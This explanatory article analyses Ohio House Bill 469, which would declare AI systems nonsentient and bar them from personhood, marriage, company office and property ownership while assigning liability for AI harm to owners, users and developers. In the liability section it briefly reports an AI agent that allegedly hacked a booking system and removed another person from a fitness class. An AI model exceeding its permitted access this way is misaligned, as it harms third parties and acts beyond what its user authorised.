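# Ohio House Bill 469: the 2025 proposal to declare AI nonsentient and bar it from legal personhood

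## What is House Bill 469, and what has happened to it?

House Bill 469 is a proposed Ohio law that would declare all AI systems nonsentient, meaning unable to feel or experience, and bar them from being legal persons, marrying, holding office in a company or owning property. It would hold people and companies responsible for the harm that AI systems cause. Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican member of the Ohio House of Representatives, introduced it on 23 September 2025. By August 2026 it had received three committee hearings but no vote, and it will lapse at the end of December 2026 unless both chambers pass it first.

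The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is five pages long and would add twelve sections to the Ohio Revised Code, the state's collected statutes. It covers software and machines that simulate humanlike cognitive functions, such as learning or problem solving, and produce outputs by computation.

### What a legal person is

A legal person is anything the law treats as a holder of rights and duties. It can own land, sign contracts, bring a lawsuit and owe money if it loses. Human beings, whom lawyers call natural persons, are legal persons, and so are companies. A trucking company owns its trucks and owes its own debts, and if it cannot pay, its creditors ordinarily have no claim on the shareholders' houses. Legislatures and courts grant legal personhood for practical reasons, and a thing can have it without being human or conscious. Companies have it although nobody thinks they feel anything,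 and a dog's ability to feel pain does not allow it to own property.

Shareholders' limited liability is also the source of the practical worry about AI personhood. If an AI system could hold property and debts in its own name, its makers might be shielded from its liabilities as shareholders are from a company's, and an injured person might be able to sue only the AI system.

The bill's definition of "person" covers natural persons and any entity that already has legal personhood under Ohio law, so companies keep their legal status, but it excludes AI systems. The bill also declares AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state". Claggett wanted both provisions, although a legislature could deny AI systems personhood without taking a view on whether a machine can feel.

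### Claggett's reasons

Claggett represents part of Licking County, east of Columbus, and has sat in the House since January 2023. He is a civil engineer and the president of a fourth-generation construction firm in Newark, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Thaddeus J. Claggett Biography*. A 2024 voter guide, Branch's *Thad Claggett*, also lists a master's degree in theology and a post as deacon chairman. He chairs the House Technology and Innovation Committee, which heard his bill. Signal Ohio, a news outlet that covered the first hearing, identified him as the sole sponsor.

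His main stated purpose is to have courts say clearly that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (Nick Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). He told Fox News that he wanted a legal framework in place before bad actors could start exploiting loopholes, with "no question regarding the legal status of AI, no matter how sophisticated". Critics in the same coverage replied that the bill might solve a problem that does not yet exist.

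Claggett's other reason is religious. He told Evans that human beings, who have the nature of "imago dei", are fundamentally different from a synthetic intelligence, however well developed. The Latin phrase means "image of God" and refers to the teaching in Genesis that God made humans in his own likeness. On this view, the difference is one of kind, so no gain in ability can remove it. Claggett said that if a donkey could speak, "that does not make the donkey a human", perhaps alluding to the talking donkey in the Book of Numbers. His view explains why he describes the bill as an attempt to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient", rather than as a rule for present systems that leaves later ones to later legislatures.

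As an argument against legal personhood, this would also rule out personhood for companies, which do not bear the image of God either but whose personhood the bill leaves alone. The argument is a better reason for refusing AI the dignity that people owe one another, which is a moral standing that could exist without a legal one. The bill's purpose concerning the courts does not depend on theology. A rule that holds humans responsible for what AI does works equally well whether or not AI has experiences, and a legislator who rejects Claggett's religious premise could still vote for it.

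### Three hearings in autumn 2025

The House referred the bill to Claggett's committee on 1 October 2025, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. The Legislative Service Commission, the legislature's research office, then wrote the two documents that usually accompany an Ohio bill. Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) summarizes the bill in plain language. Meeker's *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* (2025) found no direct fiscal effect on the state or on local government.

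The committee heard six witnesses over three sittings. The dates and stances below come from the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page.

| Hearing | Witness | Organization | Registered as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | Thad Claggett | Ohio House of Representatives | Proponent |
| 4 November 2025 | Brendan Steinhauser | The Alliance for Secure AI | Proponent |
| 4 November 2025 | John Crisp | Falcon Forge AI, LLC | Proponent |
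| 13 November 2025 | Stephanie Stock | Ohio Advocates for Medical Freedom | Interested party |
| 13 November 2025 | David Edmonson | TechNet | Opponent |
| 13 November 2025 | Cory Scott | Center for Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection, Cleveland State University | Interested party |

An interested party is a witness who registers neither for nor against a bill. Scott registered as one but asked for four changes, including a narrower definition of AI and an exemption for open-source developers. Stock also registered as one, which means only that Ohio Advocates for Medical Freedom took no formal side. Evans' account of the testimony does not mention the group. The only registered opponent was TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms. It objected to the definition of AI and the liability rules. Steinhauser praised the liability rules for closing a loophole that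 companies might use.

### The marriage ban and the late-night joke

Outside the Statehouse, the ban on marrying an AI system drew more notice than the liability rules. In a list of Ohio's pending AI bills, Axios singled out the ban as the part that had "attracted attention", and Fox News put it near the top of its story. Pluribus News' *States want to clarify* presented the bill as the latest of that year's measures on AI personhood.

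Stephen Colbert discussed the bill on the *Late Show* in October 2025 and said of Claggett, "No wonder he's against technology, his name is 200 years old." According to Evans, Claggett took the jokes in stride. After a committee hearing the next month, he read aloud a post about a woman in Japan who had married her AI boyfriend. "It's actually happened, okay?" he said. The post is evidence that someone wanted such a marriage, but not that a court or registry recognized one.

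Claggett conceded that this part of the bill was "amusing" but said he was after something much bigger. Fox News reported that he was concerned about the powers a spouse has, such as making medical or financial decisions for a partner. He was still giving that answer in February 2026, when WYSU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* noted the ridicule and described his aim as keeping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions.

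Fox News also cited a survey by Fractl, a marketing firm, in which 22 percent of users said they had formed an emotional connection with a chatbot and 3 percent considered one a romantic partner. Sixteen percent had wondered whether the AI they were talking to was sentient. Because it comes from a marketing firm, the survey is weak evidence of how common these experiences are, but it suggests that some people do have the confusion Claggett wants the law to prevent.

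### The amendment that did not appear

After the November testimony, Claggett told Evans that he had heard the feedback and that amendments were coming. He planned to start with the definition of AI, "to tighten up that language on what we mean, what we don't mean." Scott had pointed out that the definition would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation, and TechNet had said it could cover "any data-driven or rules-based software". On a smaller point, Strohacker had noted that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

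Later that month, Claggett said his committee had about 15 AI-related measures before it and had already amended most of them. He expected many to "ultimately get out of committee" after meetings resumed in the new year (State Affairs, *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws*, 2025).

House Bill 469 did not get out of committee in the months that followed. In February 2026, WYSU reported that none of the AI bills it had looked at, including this one, was close to passing. In April, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* status page still listed the current version as "As Introduced". The committee's page for the bill, the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation*, showed the same three hearings and no amendment as late as August.

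House Bill 469 stayed in committee even though its sponsor, Claggett, was the chair. The same committee amended and reported another AI bill, House Bill 392, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which would limit further regulation of certain computing systems. None of this coverage includes an explanation from Claggett of why his own bill did not advance.

### Pressure from Washington

While the committee was at work, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The US Senate had removed a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget measure in mid-2025. That November, House Republicans considered adding a new version to the annual defense bill, and Claggett joined 280 state lawmakers from both parties in a letter opposing it.

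He objected only in part, telling State Affairs that he did not disagree with President Trump about having one national system "on some of the stuff". But he said he would not "allow Ohioans to be damaged by AI in criminals' hands" while waiting for it, and he noted that the states had moved faster than Congress.

Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules in December 2025. It pressures states partly through funding, since those whose AI rules are too "onerous" can lose access to some federal money, according to WCPO, a Cincinnati television station. Two Ohio lawmakers, Republican senator Louis Blessing and Democratic representative Christine Cockley, responded with resolutions condemning the order, according to WDTN's *Ohio lawmakers push back on White House AI resolution* (2025). The Ohio Chamber of Commerce partly shared the president's concern about a patchwork of state laws.

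In April 2026, after the White House had published a framework for national AI legislation, Claggett came closest to suggesting that any of this had delayed House Bill 469. He wanted his committee to study the framework and said of Congress that "how fast they act has a bearing on how we act", but he was talking about the committee's AI work as a whole (State Affairs, *White House AI framework draws lawmakers' attention*, 2026).

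A month later, WCPO asked legislative leaders why Ohio's AI bills had stalled. House Speaker Matt Huffman said the technology was hard to understand and raised doubts about how far a state may regulate something that crosses state lines. Senate President Rob McColley pointed to the committee process. The bills discussed dealt with deepfakes, chatbots that encourage self-harm, and AI-made child abuse material, and nobody WCPO quoted mentioned personhood.

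Federal pressure may therefore be part of the explanation, but there is no direct evidence for this, and there are reasons to doubt that it was decisive. The Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) that states were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after Trump's warning. Much of House Bill 469 also deals with marriage, company office and property, which states have long governed. The bill's liability rules look more exposed to a federal challenge than its declaration about sentience.

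### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Lawmakers have little time left to pass House Bill 469 before their December deadline. On 9 November 2026, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Morgan Trau, 2026) reported that the state still had no substantial AI regulation, although lawmakers in both parties were trying to change that. Three days later, *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* (Brian Ford, 2026) counted eight AI-related bills in Claggett's committee. House Bill 469 is presumably one of them, because it was still there in August. *What we're watching at the Ohio Statehouse as term nears end* (Tyler Buchanan, 2026) listed abortion, gun rights and data centers among the subjects dominating the end of the term.

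The deadline is firm because the Ohio General Assembly works in two-year terms. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by December 31 of the second year must start over, according to Axios' *Ohio bills we're watching during the lame duck season* (2024). WOSU's *2024 Year in Review* (2024) describes a contentious higher-education bill that passed the Senate in the summer of 2023 but died when lawmakers adjourned in December 2024. House Bill 469 has much further to go than that bill did. On the April status page, seven steps were still unchecked, from a favorable committee report to delivery to the governor.

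Once a bill lapses, any member of the next General Assembly could file the same text under a new number. Claggett's term ends on 31 December 2026, the day the bill expires. He won his second term in 2024 with 59.1 percent of the vote, according to a preliminary count in The Reporting Project, and Ballotpedia's *Thaddeus Claggett* lists him as a candidate for the same seat in 2026.

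## What would change if Ohio law called AI nonsentient and not a person?

Very little would change in the short run. No American court treats an AI system as a legal person, and Ohio's marriage and corporation laws already keep AI systems from becoming spouses or company directors. The only government said to have treated one as a legal person is Saudi Arabia's, which announced in 2017 that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen. It never released a document to confirm this, and *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) calls the announcement a likely publicity stunt.

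The first five sections of House Bill 469 would state the existing legal position explicitly and extend it to some roles that current law does not mention. They would also add two rules that seem to be new to Ohio. One would declare AI nonsentient, and the other would require an AI system's assets to be assigned to a human being or a company.

### What counts as AI, and what counts as a person

Section 1357.01 of the bill defines AI as software, a machine or a system that meets two conditions. It must be "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning and problem solving, and it must produce outputs through "data-driven algorithms, rules-based logic, or other computational methods". Every program uses computational methods, so the second condition excludes almost nothing. Whether something counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on the first condition, and the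 bill gives no measure of how humanlike a function has to be.

Cory Scott's examples of spellcheck and GPS navigation probably meet both conditions. A navigation app solves the problem of finding a route, which people used to do with a paper map, and spellcheck guesses which word a writer meant. A judge might read "cognitive" more narrowly, but nothing in the bill's text requires that.

The bill's broad definition of AI mostly does no harm in the bans in the first five sections, because nobody loses anything if spellcheck cannot marry or sit on a board. The breadth matters more in the later sections, which impose duties on the people who make and use AI. It also matters more in the first five sections when the AI is part of someone's body or handles property.

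In *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025), Heather Alexander, a human rights lawyer, and Jonathan Simon, a philosopher, consider people who have AI in their bodies. Alexander and Simon, who direct the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, imagine an implant that uses AI to restore memory in a patient with Alzheimer's disease, and a bionic limb whose software interprets nerve signals. They ask whether a person is partly AI if AI handles some of their thinking or movement, and whether a veteran with such a limb could still marry.

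The limb may well be an AI system under the bill, but the veteran is not. The bill's definition of "person" begins with natural persons, which includes a human being with a prosthesis. The marriage ban stops an AI system from being a spouse and does not mention people who wear or carry one. To rule otherwise, a court would have to treat the veteran and the limb as a single "system" that merely simulates human thought, and then decide that excluding AI systems overrides including natural persons. Alexander and Simon concede that the drafters surely did not intend this. Adding a sentence to the bill saying that no device makes a human being an AI system would settle the question.

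The bill's definition of "person" would not change current law for companies. Chapter 1701 of the Ohio Revised Code, which covers corporations, already counts corporations, partnerships and limited liability companies as persons.

### Denying both the status and the capacities

The effect of a ban on AI personhood depends on what legal personhood is, and legal scholars have two main theories. The older one, which Liebman calls the orthodox theory, goes back to the early twentieth-century jurists John Chipman Gray and John Salmond. They held that a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, whatever its nature. If the law gave rights to an elephant or a computer, it would be a legal person.

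The orthodox theory is simple, but it is hard to reconcile with how the law treats infants and animals. If rights protect the choices of those able to make them, as some philosophers hold, then newborns have no rights, yet the law treats them as persons. Others hold that rights protect interests, which would mean that animals already have rights because cruelty laws protect them, yet judges keep ruling that animals are not persons.

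The legal scholar Visa Kurki proposed the bundle theory to deal with these cases. It treats personhood as a cluster of separate capacities and protections, none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own. Some are active, such as making contracts, bringing lawsuits and bearing liability. Others are passive, such as owning property, being protected from bodily harm and not being someone else's property. A baby has most of the passive items and few of the active ones, and is a person. Enslaved people in the United States could face criminal punishment, but the law typically did not count them as persons.

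House Bill 469 would deny AI systems personhood under either theory. Section 1357.02 withholds "any form of legal personhood", and other sections deny specific capacities one by one.

| Capacity or protection | Treatment in House Bill 469 |
|---|---|
| Marrying | Barred by section 1357.03 |
| Holding company office | Barred by section 1357.04 |
| Owning property | Barred by section 1357.05 |
| Bearing liability | Barred by section 1357.08 |
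| Making contracts and bringing lawsuits | No separate ban, but the general ban on personhood probably covers both |
| Protection from harm | No separate ban, but the declaration of nonsentience removes the usual reason for it |
| Not being property | Not mentioned, though the bill assumes that AI systems have owners |

The bill is clearer than a bare ban on personhood because it removes capacities individually. Liebman, writing about the laws of Idaho and Utah, objects that a statute denying "personhood" leaves judges guessing which parts of personhood it forbids. The Ohio bill specifies this for property, office, marriage and liability, but it does not resolve all of Liebman's examples. For instance, whether a court could give a robot a right to a power source would depend on whether one right amounts to a "form" of personhood.

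Some scholars want AI systems to be legal persons so that an injured party could hold the system itself liable when its decisions are opaque or contrary to what its makers intended. John Crisp, founder of the Toledo company FalconForge AI, took the opposite position when he testified for the bill. According to The Blade's *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025), he told the committee that AI is "not a moral actor" and that every algorithm has "a human author, a human deployer, and a human beneficiary" who must remain answerable.

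Crisp did not think denying personhood would be enough. He asked for mandatory audit trails showing which human made which decision, when, and on what data. He also wanted standards to keep an AI system's reasoning readable by humans, and checks on its factual accuracy and its consequences for people. The bill does not require audit trails. This is a gap, because a rule that some human is responsible does not help a court find out which one.

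### The declaration that AI cannot feel

Section 1357.02 would also declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes and prohibit treating them under the law as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The bill defines none of these terms. These provisions would bind courts and state agencies, which could not accept evidence that a particular system feels something.

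Ohio could bar AI from legal personhood without declaring it nonsentient, since the law already treats companies as persons though they have no feelings, and does not treat animals as persons though they do. The declaration would still matter if some future AI system could suffer. A state might want to protect such a system without letting it own property or sue, much as Idaho and Utah require people to feed and care for certain animals and forbid torturing them without treating animals as persons. A ban on personhood alone would arguably allow such protection, but the nonsentience clause would leave Ohio's courts with no basis for it.

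Alexander and Simon object that whether something has feelings is a question of fact, not one for the law to decide. They point out that Ohio does not let people marry animals and never had to declare animals incapable of feeling to forbid it. They contrast the bill with the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that ties the legal finding of death to medical evidence. Under House Bill 469, no test could legally establish that an AI system was conscious.

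Legislatures sometimes write facts into law. Tony Rost, who directs an organization called The Harder Problem, accepts in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that this usually works. Legal definitions of death and intoxication rest on broad scientific agreement. There is a fair amount of agreement about whether current AI systems are conscious, but much less about future ones. Rost writes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, and Alexander and Simon also think today's systems are unlikely to be conscious.

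Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. The respondents work on AI and are not necessarily experts in consciousness. Rost also describes research from April 2026 in which the AI company Anthropic found emotion-like representations inside its own model that affect how the model behaves. Anthropic's researchers cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. A declaration limited to present systems would therefore probably be true, but the Ohio clause also covers all future systems.

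Rost's main complaint is that such laws lack a sunset clause, which would make them expire unless the legislature renewed them, and don't provide for scientific review. He proposes either a ten-year sunset or a requirement that legislators reconsider the law if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Either would leave the ban on AI personhood in force in the meantime.

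He overstates the point when he writes that these laws close the question "permanently". House Bill 469 would be an ordinary statute, and a later General Assembly could repeal any part of it by majority vote with the governor's signature, or by overriding a veto. Ohio legislators often amend old statutes, and amendments to three sections of the state's marriage chapter took effect in 2025 alone. But the same chapter still contains a ban on same-sex marriage, which the US Supreme Court made unenforceable in 2015. An outdated clause stays in place if legislators do nothing, whereas a sunset clause would require them to vote again to keep it.

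Claggett wants a permanent line between AI and people. He told Evans that Ohio needs clear legal distinctions before AI becomes fully part of daily life, because its courts are not ready for "fake systems that portray human activity". Apart from his religious reasons, there is a practical case for a fixed rule. Judges would not have to hear expert witnesses argue over whether a chatbot is conscious every time a defendant blamed the software, and a company could not gain anything in court by advertising its product as conscious. But the bill's bans on AI personhood and AI liability would achieve this without declaring AI nonsentient, because a judge who cannot hold a machine liable has no reason to ask whether it feels.

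Scott would keep a declaration but change its wording from "sentience" to "consciousness". He reasoned that animals are sentient but nobody considers them rational decision makers, while consciousness suggests autonomy, reflective thought and self-awareness. The change would be smaller than it sounds, because the second half of section 1357.02 already denies AI systems consciousness and self-awareness. It could also make the declaration harder to defend. An AI system can produce something that looks like reflective thought more easily than it can show that it feels pain, so a future system's behavior would seem to contradict a denial of consciousness, in Scott's sense, before a denial of sentience. Alexander and Simon treat the two words as equivalents, which is a good reason for the bill to define whichever one it uses.

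Scott's other suggestion concerns what users believe. He recommended borrowing a requirement from the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, that AI systems regularly disclose that they are not human. A reminder on the screen would probably do more to dispel the illusion than a line in the Revised Code that few users will read.

### Marriage

Section 1357.03 would bar an AI system from being a spouse or domestic partner, or from having any similar legal status with a human or another AI system. Any attempt to create such a union would be void, but the section sets no penalty, so people could still hold a ceremony with a chatbot.

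A marriage to a chatbot would have no legal effect in Ohio today. *Chapter 3101* of the Ohio Revised Code allows only "male persons" and "female persons" aged 18 or older to marry, with an exception for some 17-year-olds. Applicants ordinarily appear in person at the probate court, state their age, place of birth and parents' names under oath, and show a document such as a birth certificate or passport. A chatbot could do none of this, so the ceremony in Japan that Claggett read about would not be a valid marriage in Ohio either. The ban would add only marginal cases: domestic partnerships, unions between two AI systems, and any AI marriage that another state or country might one day recognize.

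Alexander and Simon cite a survey to show that the stakes are high. The Center for Democracy and Technology asked about 1,000 students in grades 9 to 12, and 19 percent said that they or someone they knew had had a "romantic relationship" with an AI. Several friends could have answered yes because of the same student, so the share who had such a relationship themselves may be far lower. The survey also does not show that any of them wanted to marry an AI.

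Brendan Steinhauser shared Claggett's concern about the medical and financial decisions that a spouse can make. The marriage ban would keep an AI system from gaining those powers by marrying someone. People can also grant them outside marriage by signing a power of attorney, which the bill does not mention, though its general ban on personhood would probably stop anyone from naming an AI system in one. The marriage section would not stop a human spouse from asking a chatbot what to do and following its advice, which seems a likelier way for AI to influence a family's medical decisions.

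Alexander and Simon would prefer a narrow rule against contracts or ceremonies that purport to create a marriage with a text-based language model. Such a rule would avoid metaphysical questions, but it would soon be outdated. Many chatbots already speak and process images, and a ban tied to one design would lead to disputes about whether it covers the next one.

### Company office

Under section 1357.04, an AI system could not serve as an officer, director, manager "or similar role" in a corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and any such appointment would be void. The Ohio Revised Code already requires directors to be natural persons aged at least 18, so the section would extend the restriction to the other roles. Some scholars think an AI system might one day be better qualified than a human to serve on a board, but the bill would bar AI systems from serving regardless of performance.

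The section does not mention public office or employees, although WYSU quoted Claggett in February 2026 as saying that AI systems could not be "employees, or employers" under Ohio law. He may have been inferring this from the ban on personhood, since something that cannot make a contract cannot hire or be hired. No section of the bill would stop a company from giving a worker's tasks to software.

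The word "manager" is difficult to apply because many companies use software to assign shifts or rank job applicants, and much of that software is AI under the bill's broad definition. The section forbids an AI system to "serve" as a manager, which could cover a program that does a manager's work without the title. But it voids only the appointment and does not address the decisions, so a shift schedule made by software would presumably stand. A human director who approved whatever an AI system recommended would also comply, which limits how far the section can keep human judgment in charge of a company.

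### Property

The first of section 1357.05's two parts would prevent the law from recognizing AI systems as able to own, control or hold title to property, including land, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. Federal law already has this effect for copyright. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that an AI system cannot be an author under the Copyright Act.

The second part assigns all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". Those may be three different parties. Suppose a designer in Dayton makes a logo by operating an image generator that one company developed and another deployed on its website. The bill does not rank the three, and it does not provide that a contract between them would settle the matter. The designer's claim seems the most natural,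 but the text does not guarantee it.

The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* focuses on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital assets when preset conditions are met. The advocacy group, which favors light regulation, warns that Ohio could make these contracts legally void because they control property and follow rules. The group overlooks the first half of the bill's definition of AI. A program that releases a payment on a fixed date does not obviously simulate human thought, although a trading bot might. The section also lacks the word "void". As Strohacker's analysis reflects, the first five sections void only attempted marriages and appointments to company office.

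The bill's text gives less support to the group's worry that declaring that AI cannot "act" as a person or "serve" in any capacity might keep AI from expressing human viewpoints. The bill contains no such declaration. It uses "serve" only in the section on company roles, and its first five sections don't restrict what an AI system may write or what people may publish with its help. If the bill discouraged speech, it would do so through its later rules on liability for an AI system's output.

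The objection about smart contracts is partly right. Some of these programs run without anyone in charge after their release, and the Consumer Choice Center notes that by design no single person may own them. If such a program counted as AI, the second part of section 1357.05 would still require a responsible person. The most likely candidate might be a programmer who wrote the code years earlier, who could then legally own other people's money without being able to access it.

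## Who would answer for harm caused by an AI system?

Under House Bill 469, the owner or user of an AI system would answer for the harm it causes, and its developer or manufacturer could also be liable if a defect caused the harm. The AI system could never be liable. The bill is unclear about how to divide responsibility among the people and companies involved, and it leaves open whether an owner who took every reasonable precaution would still have to pay.

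### Owners, developers and users

The bill defines a developer as the party primarily responsible for designing, coding and first creating an AI system. A manufacturer produces or supplies one for distribution or sale. An owner is anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. The word "creates" apparently makes every developer an owner too.

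The bill treats owners and developers differently. Section 1357.06(A) makes the owner or user responsible for "any direct or indirect harm," even if someone misused the system. Section 1357.06(B) protects developers from blame for other people's misuse unless they were negligent or the design was defective. A company that is both owner and developer could therefore be responsible under the first rule and protected under the second.

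A court could avoid most of this conflict by relying on the last words of section 1357.06(A), which limit responsibility to the owner or user "who directed or employed the AI". A developer that sold a program and had no part in using it neither directed nor employed it. But many AI companies run their systems on their own servers, so they also operate what they created. The duty of oversight in section 1357.07 applies to all owners, whether or not they directed the AI.

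The bill does not define "user." Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Under the Ohio bill, the man would probably count as a user who directed the AI, and so would be responsible for a hack he may not have wanted. The company that ran the agent might also be responsible, but the bill has no rule for dividing the cost between them.

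### An AI agent sends money to the wrong account

Suppose a bookkeeping firm in Toledo pays clients' bills with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks without a person approving each step. The agent sends $40,000 of a client's money to the wrong account, and the recipient disappears. Under the bill, the firm would be an owner because it deployed the agent, and the vendor that built the agent would be the developer.

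| What went wrong | The firm | The vendor, as developer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was defective | Responsible under section 1357.06(A) | Possibly liable under section 1357.06(B), but the loss is purely financial |
| The firm failed to supervise the agent | Responsible, and probably negligent under section 1357.07 | Not liable unless it was also negligent or the design was defective |
| Neither was at fault | Unclear | Not liable |

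If the agent was defective, the client could first bring a claim against the firm, which could not escape responsibility by blaming the vendor. A claim against the vendor would be harder because Section 1357.06(B) makes developers liable for defects "consistent with principles of product liability". Under Section 2307.71 of the Ohio Revised Code, "harm" in product liability means death, physical injury, serious emotional distress or physical damage to property other than the product. Missing money is "economic loss", which does not count as harm under the statute.

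House Bill 469 does not define harm, so a court would have to choose between the ordinary meaning, which includes losing $40,000, and the narrower one in product liability law. Even under the narrower meaning, the client might still have a claim under judge-made common law, because the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 2307.72* (2001) allows people to seek compensation for economic loss outside the product liability statute. The firm could also sue the vendor under their contract, if its terms allowed that.

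The client or the firm would also have to show that the agent was defective, and one wrong payment does not prove that. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 2307.74*, a product has a manufacturing defect if it differs materially from its specifications or from otherwise identical units. Copies of a program are usually identical, so a dispute about an AI agent would more often be about its design. *Section 2307.75* (2005) treats a design as defective if its foreseeable risks exceeded its benefits when the product left the manufacturer's control. The design of an agent that saved firms a lot of work and very rarely misdirected a payment might not be defective under that rule.

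Liability is easiest to establish when an owner fails to supervise an AI system. Section 1357.07 requires owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any system that could reasonably be expected to affect human welfare, property or public safety. An agent with access to clients' accounts clearly qualifies, and a court could readily find negligence if the firm that owned it let it send any amount without a human check. But the bill states only that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", and does not specify whether proper oversight means approving every payment or reviewing a sample each month.

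The client might not have to explain why the agent chose the wrong account. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

### When nobody was careless

Now suppose that the vendor tested the agent thoroughly and the firm checked its payments carefully, but both missed an error that no reasonable check would have caught. Read alone, section 1357.06(A) makes the firm pay, because it holds the owner or user responsible for any harm. That would be strict liability, which applies even when no one was careless. Courts have applied it to certain products, dangerous animals and other abnormally dangerous activities, according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a California AI bill by the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

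Other parts of the Ohio bill suggest that fault matters. If the firm had to pay whether or not it was at fault, section 1357.07's rule on negligent supervision would add little. Section 1357.10 makes owners responsible for "demonstrating adequate safety features and risk controls", and this duty would also be largely pointless if good controls made no difference to liability.

A court could therefore read section 1357.06(A) as identifying whom to sue, while ordinary negligence law decides whether that party pays. The wording partly supports this reading, because section 1357.06(A) refers to "responsibility" and section 1357.06(B) to being "liable". On this reading, the client would bear the loss. But Strohacker's summary for legislators describes the bill as holding users "liable for harm caused by the AI system" and does not mention fault. Both readings are plausible, and the General Assembly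 could clarify which one it intends by adding a sentence to the bill.

A good argument for making the firm pay is that it chose the agent, profits from it and can buy insurance, while the client had no say. The argument is much weaker for everything else the bill's broad definition of AI covers. A delivery driver who carefully followed a GPS route could be strictly liable for any harm the route caused. Strict liability would be easier to defend if it applied only to systems that act without human approval and can do serious damage.

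The bill defines "emergent properties," a term that might have helped assign responsibility for harm, but never uses it. The term covers unanticipated or higher-level behaviors that an AI system's creators did not specifically program, which can cause harm even when no one was careless. An earlier draft may have included a rule about who pays for that harm, but the introduced version does not.

### Has "the AI did it" ever worked in court?

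Evans reported that Brendan Steinhauser wanted to close a loophole that would let a company deploy an AI system that causes financial or physical harm and then deny responsibility for what its "AI agent" had done.

No court appears to have accepted that defense. The best-known attempt came after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline denied that it was liable for the chatbot's advice. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

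Under California's AB 316, quoted in a letter from the University of San Diego (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. California banned this defense although the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no examples of defendants who had succeeded with it, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that anyone had tried it in the state.

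Section 1357.08 of the Ohio bill would instead void "any attempt to hold an AI system liable". The Toledo firm could not ask a court to make the agent pay, but it could still argue that it was not negligent because nobody could have foreseen the agent's mistake. California's rule addresses the defendant's excuse more directly, although defendants there can still present evidence against the plaintiff's case.

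A company is more likely to blame another human than the machine. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for western states, ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose agent used customers' Amazon accounts. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). The court found that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law.

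The ruling does not bind Ohio's courts, and according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for harm in other kinds of cases. But the ruling shows that a court can refuse to treat AI as a person and still decide that its maker is not responsible. Steinhauser's argument is a reasonable case for prevention, but the loophole does not seem to exist in Ohio's courts now.

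A critic of the bill argues that section 1357.08 could leave victims with no one to sue. *Open Letter to Ohio House Reps*, which its author emailed to each member of Claggett's committee, describes a hypothetical agent that keeps running after its deployer has died, or whose deployer is unknown. Even if the agent offered to pay for the damage and held enough Bitcoin to do so, no court could hold it liable.

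A commenter on the letter pointed out that if the deployer has died, the victim could try to sue the estate. Section 1357.05 might help by assigning the agent's assets to the person responsible for it. An unknown deployer is a more serious problem, but computer viruses already raise it, and victims cannot sue an AI system under current law either. Ohio could let courts seize the agent's Bitcoin for the victims without making the agent a person, but the bill does not provide for this.

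### Does existing law already cover defective AI?

TechNet told the committee that "existing product liability law already covers negligent or defective design". It argued that a separate system for AI would only add uncertainty and lawsuits. It also said the liability provisions posed "an existential risk" for developers, meaning that the provisions could put developers out of business.

Cory Scott disagreed about the existing law, telling the committee that product liability generally does not cover software because software is not tangible personal property. Ohio Revised Code section 2307.71 supports him, since it limits "product" to tangible personal property, including components. Software built into a robot might therefore be covered as part of the robot, but the Toledo firm's agent, which exists only as software, probably would not be.

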